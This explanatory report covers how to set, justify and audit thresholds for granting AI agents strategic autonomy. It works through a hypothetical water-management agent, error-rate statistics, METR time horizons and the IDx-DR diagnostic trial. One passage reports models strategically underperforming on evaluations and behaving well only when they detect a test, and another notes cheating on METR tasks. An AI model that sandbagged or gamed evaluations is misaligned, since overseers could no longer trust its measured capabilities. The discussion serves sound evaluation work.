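# Qualifying an AI system for strategic autonomy: how the thresholds are set, justified and audited

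## What it means to qualify an AI system for strategic autonomy

An AI system has strategic autonomy when it has the authority to choose goals and plans and commit resources over long periods without a person approving each choice. (In foreign policy, the same phrase refers to a state's independence.) A responsible body qualifies a system for that authority by deciding, on stated evidence, that the system may act alone within stated limits. Boards and ministries have long made similar decisions about people, such as when they appoint a chief executive or a central banker, but they have almost no experience making them about software.

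Strategic autonomy is the authority to decide which goals to pursue and which commitments to make. Suppose a city wants an AI agent, meaning software that plans and takes actions toward a goal, to run its water reserves for a year. The city could have the agent carry out a step that an engineer has chosen, such as opening the north reservoir's gates to 40 per cent at six in the morning. It could instead set the goal, such as keeping every reservoir above half full until September, and let the agent choose the steps. However well the agent chooses steps, it has strategic autonomy only if the city also lets it decide what the year's water is for. It would then decide whether to hold water back in case of a second dry winter or keep the farms downstream supplied, and whether to sign a ten-year purchase contract with the next district.

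Work on planning systems makes much the same distinction. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a hierarchy in which the strategic level handles broad goals, the tactical level intermediate subgoals, and the operational level particular sequences of action. An agent at the top of the paper's scale of goal complexity can generate its own goals and interpret vague objectives. A city can grant strategic authority without noticing by giving its agent a vague objective. If it tells the agent to "manage the reserves well" but does not say how to treat farms or dry winters, the agent has to decide.

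A car can drive itself without having any strategic autonomy. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, limits the driving task to operational and tactical functions. It excludes the strategic functions of deciding whether, when and where to travel, even at Level 5, where a car can drive itself anywhere a person could.

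Under the definition used so far, somebody still has authority over even a strategically autonomous agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reserves the word "autonomous" for a system over which nobody retains authority, and calls a system "delegated" if its owner can revoke or override its goals. In those terms the water agent is delegated, however freely it picks its aims, because the council can take the job back. Qualification requires this power, since a body that cannot withdraw its permission has given up its authority over the system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think full autonomy, with no oversight or control, is undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its alignment is robust and its capabilities are significantly limited. The water agent does not meet the containment condition, because its actions affect a city's water supply.

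### Why strategic decisions are hard to test

Strategic decisions are hard to judge from a track record because there are so few of them. An agent that adjusts pumps makes thousands of decisions a year, and an examiner can count the bad ones. There might be only five strategic decisions in the same year. If each had two options and one right answer, an agent that chose by coin toss would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. If 32 such agents bid for a city's contract, the city should expect about one of them to have a perfect record.

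The outcomes of strategic decisions also come late and are ambiguous. The city won't know until next winter whether it should have held water back, and heavy rain then would make even a reckless choice look fine. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven traits of a task that affect how to delegate it, including duration, uncertainty, verifiability and reversibility. A mathematical proof is easy to check, so delegating it requires little trust in the prover. Open-ended research is hard to check, so it requires either a highly trusted delegate or extensive supervision. Strategic decisions are difficult to delegate because they take a long time to play out, and are uncertain, hard to verify and hard to reverse.

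Irreversibility makes a wrong decision more serious, and it also prevents anyone from running the decision again to see whether the agent would do better. Ordinary experience with agents does not supply the missing evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined tool calls (single actions in which an agent runs code or uses an outside service) across the company's customers. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, and 73 per cent of calls appeared to have a person in the loop somewhere. Both figures are rough, because Anthropic's own model classified each call separately, without information about the wider systems that customers had built. If they are close to correct, even a very large record of successful agent work contains little evidence about irreversible decisions.

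The farmers and the next district would have behaved differently if someone else had run the reservoirs, so a simulator cannot simply replay their past behaviour as it can replay forty years of rainfall. Once they learn that the agent buys water whenever stocks fall below 60 per cent, they will raise the price when stocks reach 61 per cent. Some of them may have agents of their own, working toward objectives that nobody at the waterworks knows, which Tomašev and colleagues expect in economies with many AI agents. Good results against the neighbours' past behaviour are therefore weak evidence of how the agent will perform after they have watched it at work.

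### Capability, permission and autonomy

Even a perfect test of strategic skill would not settle what the system should be allowed to do. Capability is what a system can do, permission is which tools, accounts and how much money its owner lets it use, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person's involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish these with two examples. An agent with only a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while an agent with many tools may stop to ask its user for feedback.

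*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI systems that ExxonMobil deliberately gives less autonomy than they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It can plan and complete the whole job from a general request, but a person approves the consequential actions because a bad repair can corrupt the data systems that depend on it. The other helps engineers work through about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company limits it to giving advice because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent right answer, and a wrong choice of equipment can't be reversed once the equipment is down the well.

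In this scheme, a system's capability determines only the maximum autonomy it can be given. The company decides how much to allow within that limit by judging whether the risk is acceptable, using its existing risk questionnaires and review process. The highest permission level, at which people set policies and the system makes decisions within them, is closest to strategic autonomy. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the levels where people instruct or supervise the system.

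Some weak systems also have wide powers. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could send email, manage files and run commands on a computer, but they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. An agent like that would keep managing the reservoirs confidently during a drought unlike any it had been built for.

People may usually err toward caution when they give AI systems autonomy, at least in coding. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of unbroken work by Anthropic's agent Claude Code (the top 0.1 per cent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly across new model releases, whereas growth due to capability alone should have come in jumps. Anthropic infers that users had been giving its models less autonomy than the models could handle. That may be right, but session length is an imperfect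 proxy for autonomy, as Anthropic grants, and an agent's ability to code for longer without help is no evidence of how well it chooses goals.

An AI system's strategic capability depends partly on what it is permitted to use. A strategically superhuman agent would be an AI agent that outperforms the best human groups at real-world strategic action, the kind of work done by leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen. Because the standard is action, meeting it depends on the agent's situation as well as its reasoning. The same software has no strategic power inside a sealed simulation but might have a great deal with a large budget and a staff. A body that grants an agent resources therefore changes the capability it has just assessed, and a test under tight limits may not predict how the agent will behave under looser ones.

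### Two kinds of threshold

A threshold is the value that a measured quantity must reach or stay under. A system that meets a qualification threshold is allowed to do more. For example, a city might let an agent decide water releases once it predicts inflows accurately enough. A danger threshold instead triggers restrictions when a system meets it. Feng and colleagues point to versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks from 2024 and 2025, which treat the ability to complete certain long tasks alone, such as AI research, as a sign of risk. Strategic skill is relevant to both kinds of threshold, because the planning ability that would make an agent good at running a city's water for a decade would also make it hard to stop if its aims were bad.

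An error in measurement therefore has opposite effects depending on which threshold the score is used for. For example, a city and a developer might both set a threshold of 80 on a test of long-range planning, the city to qualify agents and the developer to decide when a model needs safeguards. If a model whose true score is 75 gets 85, the city puts an agent that isn't capable enough in charge of its reserves, while the developer only adds safeguards the model didn't need. If a model whose true score is 85 gets 75, the city keeps its engineers in charge for another year and loses some efficiency, but the developer releases the model without the safeguards it should have had.

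A careful examiner should use the lowest plausible score when deciding whether to qualify a system and the highest plausible score when deciding whether to restrict it, so a single headline score is not enough.

Qualification also requires a different standard of proof from a danger test. Succeeding at a dangerous task one time in ten is enough to justify restricting a model, but that success rate would be far too low for a water manager. Human help also matters differently in the two kinds of test. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that cannot earn revenue alone but can do it once a user clicks "approve". A danger test that counts only unaided success would rate this agent as safer than one that needs no click, though the risk is about the same. In a qualification test, the examiner needs to know whether the agent depends on the click, because a qualified agent would have to work without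 it.

Some of the error may come from the system under test. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier language models, in controlled settings, strategically underperformed on evaluations, and others in which models detected that they were being evaluated. A model that underperforms could score below a danger threshold it would otherwise exceed. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass a qualification threshold and then behave differently once deployed. Adding more test questions of the same kind would not fix either problem.

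### The parts of a qualification

Any qualification has to name its operating domain, the range of tasks and conditions for which the system is qualified. The model is automated driving, where SAE International gives examples such as a feature that drives in dense traffic on access-controlled freeways, or one that drives within a marked-off city centre. For the water agent, the domain might be one river catchment, inflows within the recorded range and contracts below a certain sum. A car leaving its domain can pull over and stop, but a reservoir has no such resting state. If the agent stops acting, water still flows out and contracts still bind, so doing nothing is also a decision about releases. The qualification therefore has to establish who takes over when the agent leaves its domain and what happens in the meantime.

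The next step is to choose measures and set a threshold for each. Measures include predictive accuracy, coverage (the share of cases that the system decides itself instead of passing to a person), and stability (how little its results change across repeated runs, small changes of input, and time). The threshold can vary by decision. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions already delegate by approving rules rather than individual actions. It proposes that the required confidence that an action falls within the rules should rise, or at least never fall, with the severity of the action. The agent acts inside the approved region, asks at the boundary, and refers the matter upward or abstains outside it. The water agent might need modest confidence to shift a pumping schedule and near certainty to make a ten-year commitment.

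The evidence must then support a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case sets out the objectives the system must meet, the reasons for thinking it meets them, and the scope within which the argument holds.

Somebody has to accept or reject that argument and bear the consequences. Zheng and colleagues hold that an agent should never have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to answer for. This limits the deciding body as much as the machine. A water department should not qualify an agent, whatever its test scores, if the department could not explain to farmers a failed harvest that the agent caused.

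Permission should also expire. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an owner authorises an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the authority ends automatically. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose can also become invalid if the agent's tools or surroundings change. But strategic commitments can outlast the authority under either approach. A ten-year contract signed in the agent's only year of authority binds the city for nine years after that authority ends. A cap on the length of any commitment therefore seems as necessary as a cap on spending.

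Finally, the qualification needs grounds for withdrawal, written in advance. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI agents, calls for a register of every delegation, with its rationale and performance record, and for a way to return work to people "without friction or stigma", because organisations under pressure for productivity ratchet delegation upward. A rule for withdrawal after a missed forecast is easy to write, but it is much harder to specify what should count against an agent whose five decisions have not yet played out. If a city waits for the outcomes, its own engineers may have forgotten how to run the system.

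No regulator, standards body or government appears to have a test of strategic autonomy as such. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found that the field lacked even a standard way to measure degrees of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that fully autonomous agents appear in taxonomies but are not yet in operation. SAE International's levels of driving automation do not provide such a test either. The 2026 edition of its *Taxonomy*, published in September, states explicitly that it is not a safety standard.

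## How targets for accuracy, coverage and stability are calculated

The simplest way to set an accuracy target is to compare the cost of checking a decision with the average cost of leaving it unchecked. Suppose the water agent proposes a release from one of the city's reservoirs, and an engineer can check the proposal for $200. A wrong release costs the city $20,000 in flooded fields and wasted water. If the engineer checks every proposal and catches every error, each decision costs $200. If the agent acts alone and errs with probability p, each decision costs $20,000 × p on average. Acting alone is therefore cheaper only if p is below 200 / 20,000, or 1 per cent.

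The general rule is:

tolerable error rate = cost of review / loss from an error

*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) calculates the cost of a whole business process in much the same way. Its formula includes a cost for each decision an agent makes alone, a higher cost for each decision it passes to a person, and a penalty for each error it makes alone.

The rule is based on engineers catching all of the agent's errors. If they catch only half, they prevent only half of the loss, so the tolerable error rate doubles to 2 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but it would be perverse for a city to give its agent more freedom because its engineers are careless. The city should first find out what better review would cost.

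### How much testing a target takes

The city cannot observe the agent's true error rate, so it counts errors in a sample of test cases and works out which rates are implausible given that count. Suppose the agent makes no errors in n independent cases, meaning that success on one case makes success on another no more likely. If its true error rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, and it is close to 3/n. After 299 cases without an error, the bound is just under 1 per cent. Getting it under 0.01 per cent takes 29,956 cases without an error.

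Even with this bound, an agent that passes can have much less than a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. Suppose developers submit 1,000 agents, of which 990 have an error rate just over 1 per cent and ten never err. About 49 of the 990 will get through 299 cases without an error, so roughly five in six of the agents that pass will not be good enough for the city.

A single error raises the number of cases needed from 299 to 473, and two errors raise it to 628. An agent with one error in 299 cases has an upper bound on its error rate of about 1.6 per cent. But the city can't just add 174 cases whenever the first batch contains one error. An agent with a true error rate of 1 per cent would then have two chances to pass, and its probability of passing would rise from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, addressed this problem in a 2024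 example protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. Testers may repeat the tasks until the 95 per cent interval falls below the danger threshold, but they must correct for early stopping.

Good agents often fail a test this strict. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the rate the city can tolerate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 cases without an error. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is still only 74 per cent. A longer test that allows a few errors would pass more of the good agents at the same risk to the city, but the extra cases would make it more expensive.

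All of these counts assume that test cases are independent, but real cases tend to come in clusters. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 software tasks in about 80 families. If an agent completed every task and the tasks were independent, its error bound would be about 1.3 per cent. If tasks in the same family always succeeded or failed together, the 230 results would count as only 80, and the bound would be about 3.7 per cent. The true bound is probably between the two. A reservoir test has the same weakness if all 299 release decisions come from one wet spring.

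For strategic decisions the counts are hopeless. At five a year, a city would need sixty years to collect 299.

### Choosing which cases the agent decides

Selective prediction is a method for finding the cases on which an agent may be accurate enough, even if it is not accurate enough on all of them. The agent gives each proposal a confidence score, acts alone when the score exceeds a cut-off, and passes everything else to a person. Raising the cut-off lowers the agent's coverage and usually its error rate.

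To choose the cut-off, the city takes past cases with known answers that the agent did not train on. It sorts them by the agent's confidence and counts the errors above each possible cut-off. Suppose it has 10,000 such cases and the agent gets 300 of them wrong. The errors might fall like this:

| Coverage | Errors the agent makes alone | Error rate across its decisions | Error rate in the cases just added | Cost of errors and reviews |
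|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | $1.10 million |
| 80% | 32 | 0.4% | 0.9% | $1.04 million |
| 90% | 80 | 0.9% | 4.8% | $1.80 million |
| 100% | 300 | 3.0% | 22% | $6.00 million |

If the city applied its 1 per cent target to the agent's average error rate, it would choose 90 per cent coverage and pay $760,000 more than at 80 per cent. The average would meet the target even though the agent gets 4.8 per cent of the thousand added cases wrong. Leaving one of those cases to the agent costs $960 on average, while a review costs $200. The cost rule therefore has to hold for the least certain cases that the agent decides alone.

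Even 80 per cent coverage may be too high. The 3,000 cases between 50 and 80 per cent contain 27 errors, which puts the upper confidence bound on their error rate at about 1.2 per cent, slightly over the target. The city should also check its chosen cut-off on fresh cases, because trying many cut-offs on the same data tends to produce one that looks good by chance. The method also depends on the agent being less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Otherwise, a higher cut-off creates more work for the engineers without lowering the error rate.

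Coverage also depends on what the city counts as a case. Pal and Bhattacharya studied a multinational company's purchasing records, which contain 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. Their gate sends a step to a person if the records hold fewer than 50 examples of the same situation, if past practice in that situation varied too much, or if too much money is involved. They measure variation by entropy, which is zero bits if staff always took the same next step and 2 bits if they took each of four next steps equally often. With the limit at 2 bits, 72.2 per cent of steps could go ahead without a person, but only 49.6 per cent of purchases could run from start to finish without a person. With the limit at 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3 and 7.1 per cent. Both measures are correct, so a supplier and a sceptic could quote very different coverage figures for the same system.

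Pal and Bhattacharya then built a simple simulated agent from the earliest 80 per cent of purchases and tested it on the rest. With the 2-bit limit, it matched what staff had done in 63.7 per cent of the steps it took alone. If every mismatch were an error, a $200 review would be worth buying whenever an error cost more than about $550. Some mismatches were surely harmless, since staff may have had several acceptable next steps, but the records don't show which mismatches were mistakes.

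A large test can still have poor test coverage, meaning that it includes few examples from some parts of the operating domain, and good results elsewhere do not make up for that. When Pal and Bhattacharya added paperwork, value and type of staff to the current activity in their description of each situation, the number of situations grew from 42 to 668. Over 12 per cent of the recorded steps then belonged to combinations of situation and action with fewer than a thousand examples.

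### Ranges with a guarantee

Conformal prediction puts a range around each forecast so that the range contains the true value at a chosen rate. Suppose the city wants its ranges to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. It takes the agent's forecasts of monthly inflow for 99 past months that were not in the training data and records how far each forecast missed. It sorts the misses from smallest to largest and picks the 90th, which might be 12 million litres. The range for each new forecast then runs from 12 million litres below the forecast to 12 million litres above it.

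If the new month resembles the 99 old ones, its miss is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 misses. There is therefore a 90 per cent chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest old miss, in which case the true inflow falls inside the range. For n past cases and a tolerated miss rate α, the city orders the past misses from smallest to largest and picks the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even for a poor forecaster, but the ranges are wider.

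A range can be turned into a rule for action by letting the agent act alone only when the same release would be right for every inflow in the range. When the output is a choice among answers, the same method produces a set of answers, and the agent acts alone if the set contains exactly one.

The guarantee applies to statistical coverage, which is how often the range contains the truth, and holds only on average across all cases. If one month in ten is a drought month, the ranges could miss in every drought and still be right 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee also doesn't extend to the subset of cases where the agent acts alone. If the ranges are right 95 per cent of the time and the agent acts alone in half of the cases, all the misses could fall in that half, giving it a miss rate of 10 per cent.

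The method's main assumption is that future cases resemble the calibration cases, the past ones used to set the width of the range. More exactly, past and future cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This is plausible for monthly inflows in a stable climate, but it fails for the price of water from the neighbouring district once that district has watched the agent bid. Having few past decisions also limits the guarantee. With five, even a range as wide as the largest miss has a guarantee of only five in six, about 83 per cent, and a 99 per cent guarantee requires at least 99 past decisions.

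### Stability across runs, inputs and time

A stability target cannot replace an accuracy target, because an agent that opens the wrong gate every time is perfectly stable. A stability target is still useful, because an agent that changes its answer for no good reason must be wrong some of the time.

The simplest check of stability is to run the same case again. According to METR's 2024 protocol, success can vary a lot across repeated runs, even with the same agent and prompt and with the model's deliberate randomness turned off. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its Astra model answered 62.5 per cent of questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Astra's accuracy on single attempts could be anywhere from 62.5 per cent, if it failed all the other questions every time, to 92.5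 per cent, if it missed each of them only once. A buyer would need both the five-attempt figure and the single-attempt accuracy. If the failures are random, the agent can answer each question five times and use the majority answer. If it always fails the same questions, repetition won't help, but the buyer may be able to exclude that kind of question from the operating domain.

Agents seem to fail consistently on some tasks and intermittently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the results of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

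To measure stability, evaluators change something that should not matter, such as the order of the documents or the wording of the request, and count how often the agent's decision changes. A stability target can be derived from the accuracy target. If only one decision is right and the agent gives different decisions on the original and changed versions of a task, at least one of them is wrong. An agent whose decision changes in a fraction f of these pairs therefore has an average error rate of at least f/2 across the two versions. To stay within a 1 per cent limit on errors, its decision can change in at most 2 per cent of pairs. If several decisions are equally good, as they often are in strategy, some changes are harmless and this limit is too strict.

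Drift is harder to catch than poor accuracy or coverage. Suppose the farms downstream change their crops and the agent's error rate rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent. If engineers audit 100 of its decisions a month, they have a 13 per cent chance of finding no errors in the first month. But they can't treat a single error as an alarm, because even at the old rate 39 per cent of monthly audits would find at least one. If the agent makes five strategic decisions a year, the average wait for a first error at a 2 per cent rate is ten years.

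### Long tasks and METR's time horizons

An error rate that is tolerable for one decision may be far too high for a long plan. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and one error ruins the plan, it has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 independent steps (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To have a 99 per cent chance, it needs an error rate of about 0.01 per cent per step. Demonstrating that rate takes 29,956 cases without an error.

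Multiplying in this way can be too pessimistic. In the purchasing study, it predicted that 40.4 per cent of test cases would finish with no mismatch by the agent, counting every step that went to a person as correct. The real figure was 49.6 per cent. Pal and Bhattacharya attribute the difference to correlation between steps, since one correct step made the next more likely once a purchase was on a routine path. Correlation weakens the evidence from a test, but it can help an agent finish a long task. Being able to notice and undo a mistake can also help, at least where the step is reversible.

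METR measures performance on long tasks directly. It hires skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon describes task difficulty, and METR says explicitly that it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously.

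Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives these values from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
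| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person one and a half working days, but an 80 per cent chance only on tasks that take a person a little over an hour. The choice of success rate may also change which model is better. Opus 4.6 is well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 per cent and behind it at 80 per cent, although the intervals overlap too much to be sure of either ranking.

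The city's 1 per cent limit requires a 99 per cent horizon, which METR does not report. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve to 99 per cent anyway would give roughly 20 seconds for Opus 4.6 and three and a half minutes for Mythos Preview. Those numbers are too unreliable to use, because they depend on the curve's assumed shape far from the 50 per cent point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that this shape does not hold for short tasks. Between two and thirty minutes of human time, tasks hardly got harder for the AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

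The published horizons are uncertain at the long end as well. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, which includes the 50 per cent figure for Mythos Preview, and Metavert notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR's 50 per cent estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR considered neither number robust. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were still growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. But the estimates do not seem to depend much on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a changed set of tasks, the new values generally fell within the old intervals.

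A more serious objection is that the tasks are too clean. METR designs them to be self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and has found that agents do worse on messier work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. It estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The companies did not use METR's tasks or its way of timing them, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is large enough to matter. Success also varies with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI figures in which agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs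 but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing software to serve models. Anyone who relied on a single horizon to define an operating domain would miss that difference.

### Requiring all three at once

The city will probably want its agent to pass tests of accuracy, coverage and stability together. The city has to set one confidence cut-off before testing and use it in all three tests. Otherwise a developer could use a high cut-off to show high accuracy and a low one to show high coverage.

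Suppose each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing an agent that falls short on the quality it measures. An agent that falls short only on stability must still pass the stability test, so its chance of qualifying is at most 5 per cent. An agent that falls short on all three qualities has a chance of about 0.01 per cent if the test results are independent, and at most 5 per cent if they are not. Using three tests therefore doesn't require the city to make each one stricter. It would if passing any one test were enough, since the chance of wrongly qualifying an agent could then reach 15 per cent.

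Requiring an agent to pass all three tests also makes good agents more likely to fail. If each test passes a good agent 90 per cent of the time and the results are independent, the agent passes all three about 73 per cent of the time. Raising that to 90 per cent requires each test to pass good agents about 96.5 per cent of the time, which takes more test cases. Resubmission makes inadequate agents more likely to pass. A developer who enters ten slightly different versions of an inadequate agent, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

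### When nobody can price the loss

The cost rule requires a figure for the loss. If a wrong decision could cost $20 million and review still costs $200, the tolerable error rate is 0.001 per cent, and the city would need about 300,000 cases without an error. As the possible loss grows, the target approaches zero, and no number of tests can demonstrate an error rate of zero. A realistic review of a strategic decision would cost far more than $200. At $200,000, the target returns to 1 per cent, but the city would still need 299 cases without an error, which would take sixty years.

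Average cost may also be the wrong basis for the decision. A thousand losses of $20,000 total the same as one loss of $20 million, but a city might absorb the small ones over several years and go bankrupt after the large one. Some losses, such as having to abandon a village because its wells are dry, have no price that everyone affected would accept.

An alternative is to choose a tolerable probability of catastrophe directly. METR's 2024 protocol gives the example of keeping the risk of catastrophe that an AI developer imposes over its lifetime below 1 per cent. This avoids putting a price on catastrophe, but the 1 per cent figure is a judgement that no calculation supports.

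Another option is to compare the agent with people. Letting the agent act alone is worthwhile if its error rate is below h + c/L, where h is the probability that a decision is still wrong after engineers review it, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from an error. As L grows, c/L approaches zero, so the requirement becomes that the agent err no more often than the engineers. Nobody has to estimate L, provided that the agent's errors are no worse than theirs. *Measuring Reliability*, a discussion card for UK defence projects, sets the same minimum, requiring an AI system that replaces people to be at least as reliable as they were. The city would then have to measure how often its engineers get strategic decisions wrong, but they too make only about five such decisions a year.

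## Medicine: diagnosis without a doctor, and automated prescription renewal

Clinics see the same conditions thousands of times, so a medical regulator can measure both an AI system and the doctors it would replace. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a clinician reading the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that Digital Diagnostics now sells it as LumineticsCore.

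### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, and treatment works best when doctors find the damage early. But fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. IDx-DR lets patients be examined at the practice where they already get routine care.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of eye disease at ten primary-care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and then took two pictures of each eye. The software checked whether the pictures were good enough and, if they were, reported whether it had detected more than mild disease.

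A certified photographer then used a different camera to take stereoscopic pictures, which covered more than twice as much of the retina and came with a scan of its thickness. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the software's result. Their majority vote was the reference answer. IDx, the company that made the system, paid for the trial. It hired a contractor to lock the software beforehand and prevent the company from accessing it until the data were final.

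An almost identical version of the software had scored 97 per cent on a laboratory set of images, about ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the reference answer. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same flat pictures as the software, not separate photographs, so they could miss the same swelling that it missed.

The trial measured the software's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. The software flagged 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The percentages below differ slightly from what these counts give because they come from a statistical model, which corrects specificity for the extra high-risk patients the trial recruited.

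| Measure | Value the trial had to rule out | Published target | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |
| Patients with a usable result | none | 80% | 96.1% (94.6–97.3%) |

### What the 85 per cent target meant

Abràmoff and colleagues report that sensitivity exceeded an endpoint of 85 per cent. The point estimate was above 85 per cent, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8 per cent, so the trial did not rule out a true sensitivity of 82 or 83 per cent. For sensitivity, the statistical plan required the trial only to reject the hypothesis that it was below 75 per cent. The planners used 85 per cent to work out how many patients they needed. With 149 diseased patients, a system with a true sensitivity of 85 per cent would have about an 85 per cent chance of showing that its sensitivity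 was above 75 per cent.

The trial had 198 patients with the disease. On a simple binomial test, the software needed to find about 161 of them, or 81 per cent, to rule out a sensitivity of 75 per cent. To rule out 85 per cent with the same confidence, it needed to find about 179, or 90 per cent. Anyone who cites IDx-DR as a precedent for an 85 per cent threshold is therefore citing a planning assumption. For specificity, the whole confidence interval lies above both values.

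In its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA describes 85 and 82.5 per cent as performance thresholds. It attributes them to the number of patients the trial expected to enrol and to unspecified regulatory requirements. IDx had discussed the thresholds with the agency in advance. Nobody appears to have derived them from the consequences of an error, but the FDA explained why it could tolerate errors at about this rate.

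A missed case delays treatment, which the FDA considered acceptable because the disease progresses slowly and the next screening gives another chance to find it. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, but guidelines already recommend a yearly visit. These are claims about how much harm the errors cause, though neither includes a figure.

Ordinary care was also easy to improve on. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33, 34 and 73 per cent of the disease identified by the same grading standard. If half of patients attend their examinations and doctors find 73 per cent of the disease in those they examine, screening finds about 37 per cent of all disease in a given year. A system that found just over 75 per cent would find about twice as much, provided that every patient took the test and acted on the result.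 The comparison is rough because none of those ophthalmologists examined the trial's patients.

The misses were also mostly among the milder cases. The software flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight, although with so few patients the confidence interval is wide, from 86.2 to 99.9 per cent. Of the 581 people it cleared, 25 (4.3 per cent) had more than mild disease. A water department with a 1 per cent limit would reject that error rate, but patients, unlike a reservoir, can come back for another test the next year.

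### Coverage and stability

Of the 852 patients with a reference grade, 33 got no usable result, and ten of those had the disease. Under the FDA's conditions, their doctors should retest them or refer them to a specialist. If the doctors do, the practice catches 183 of the 208 patients with the disease, or 88 per cent. If the doctors send them home, it catches 173, or 83 per cent. The accuracy of a system that sometimes gives no result therefore depends partly on what people do with those cases.

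The FDA's summary puts the number of patients with no usable result at 38 in one place and 33 in another, but coverage is about 96 per cent either way. According to the trial report, another 40 patients had no reference grade. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7 per cent.

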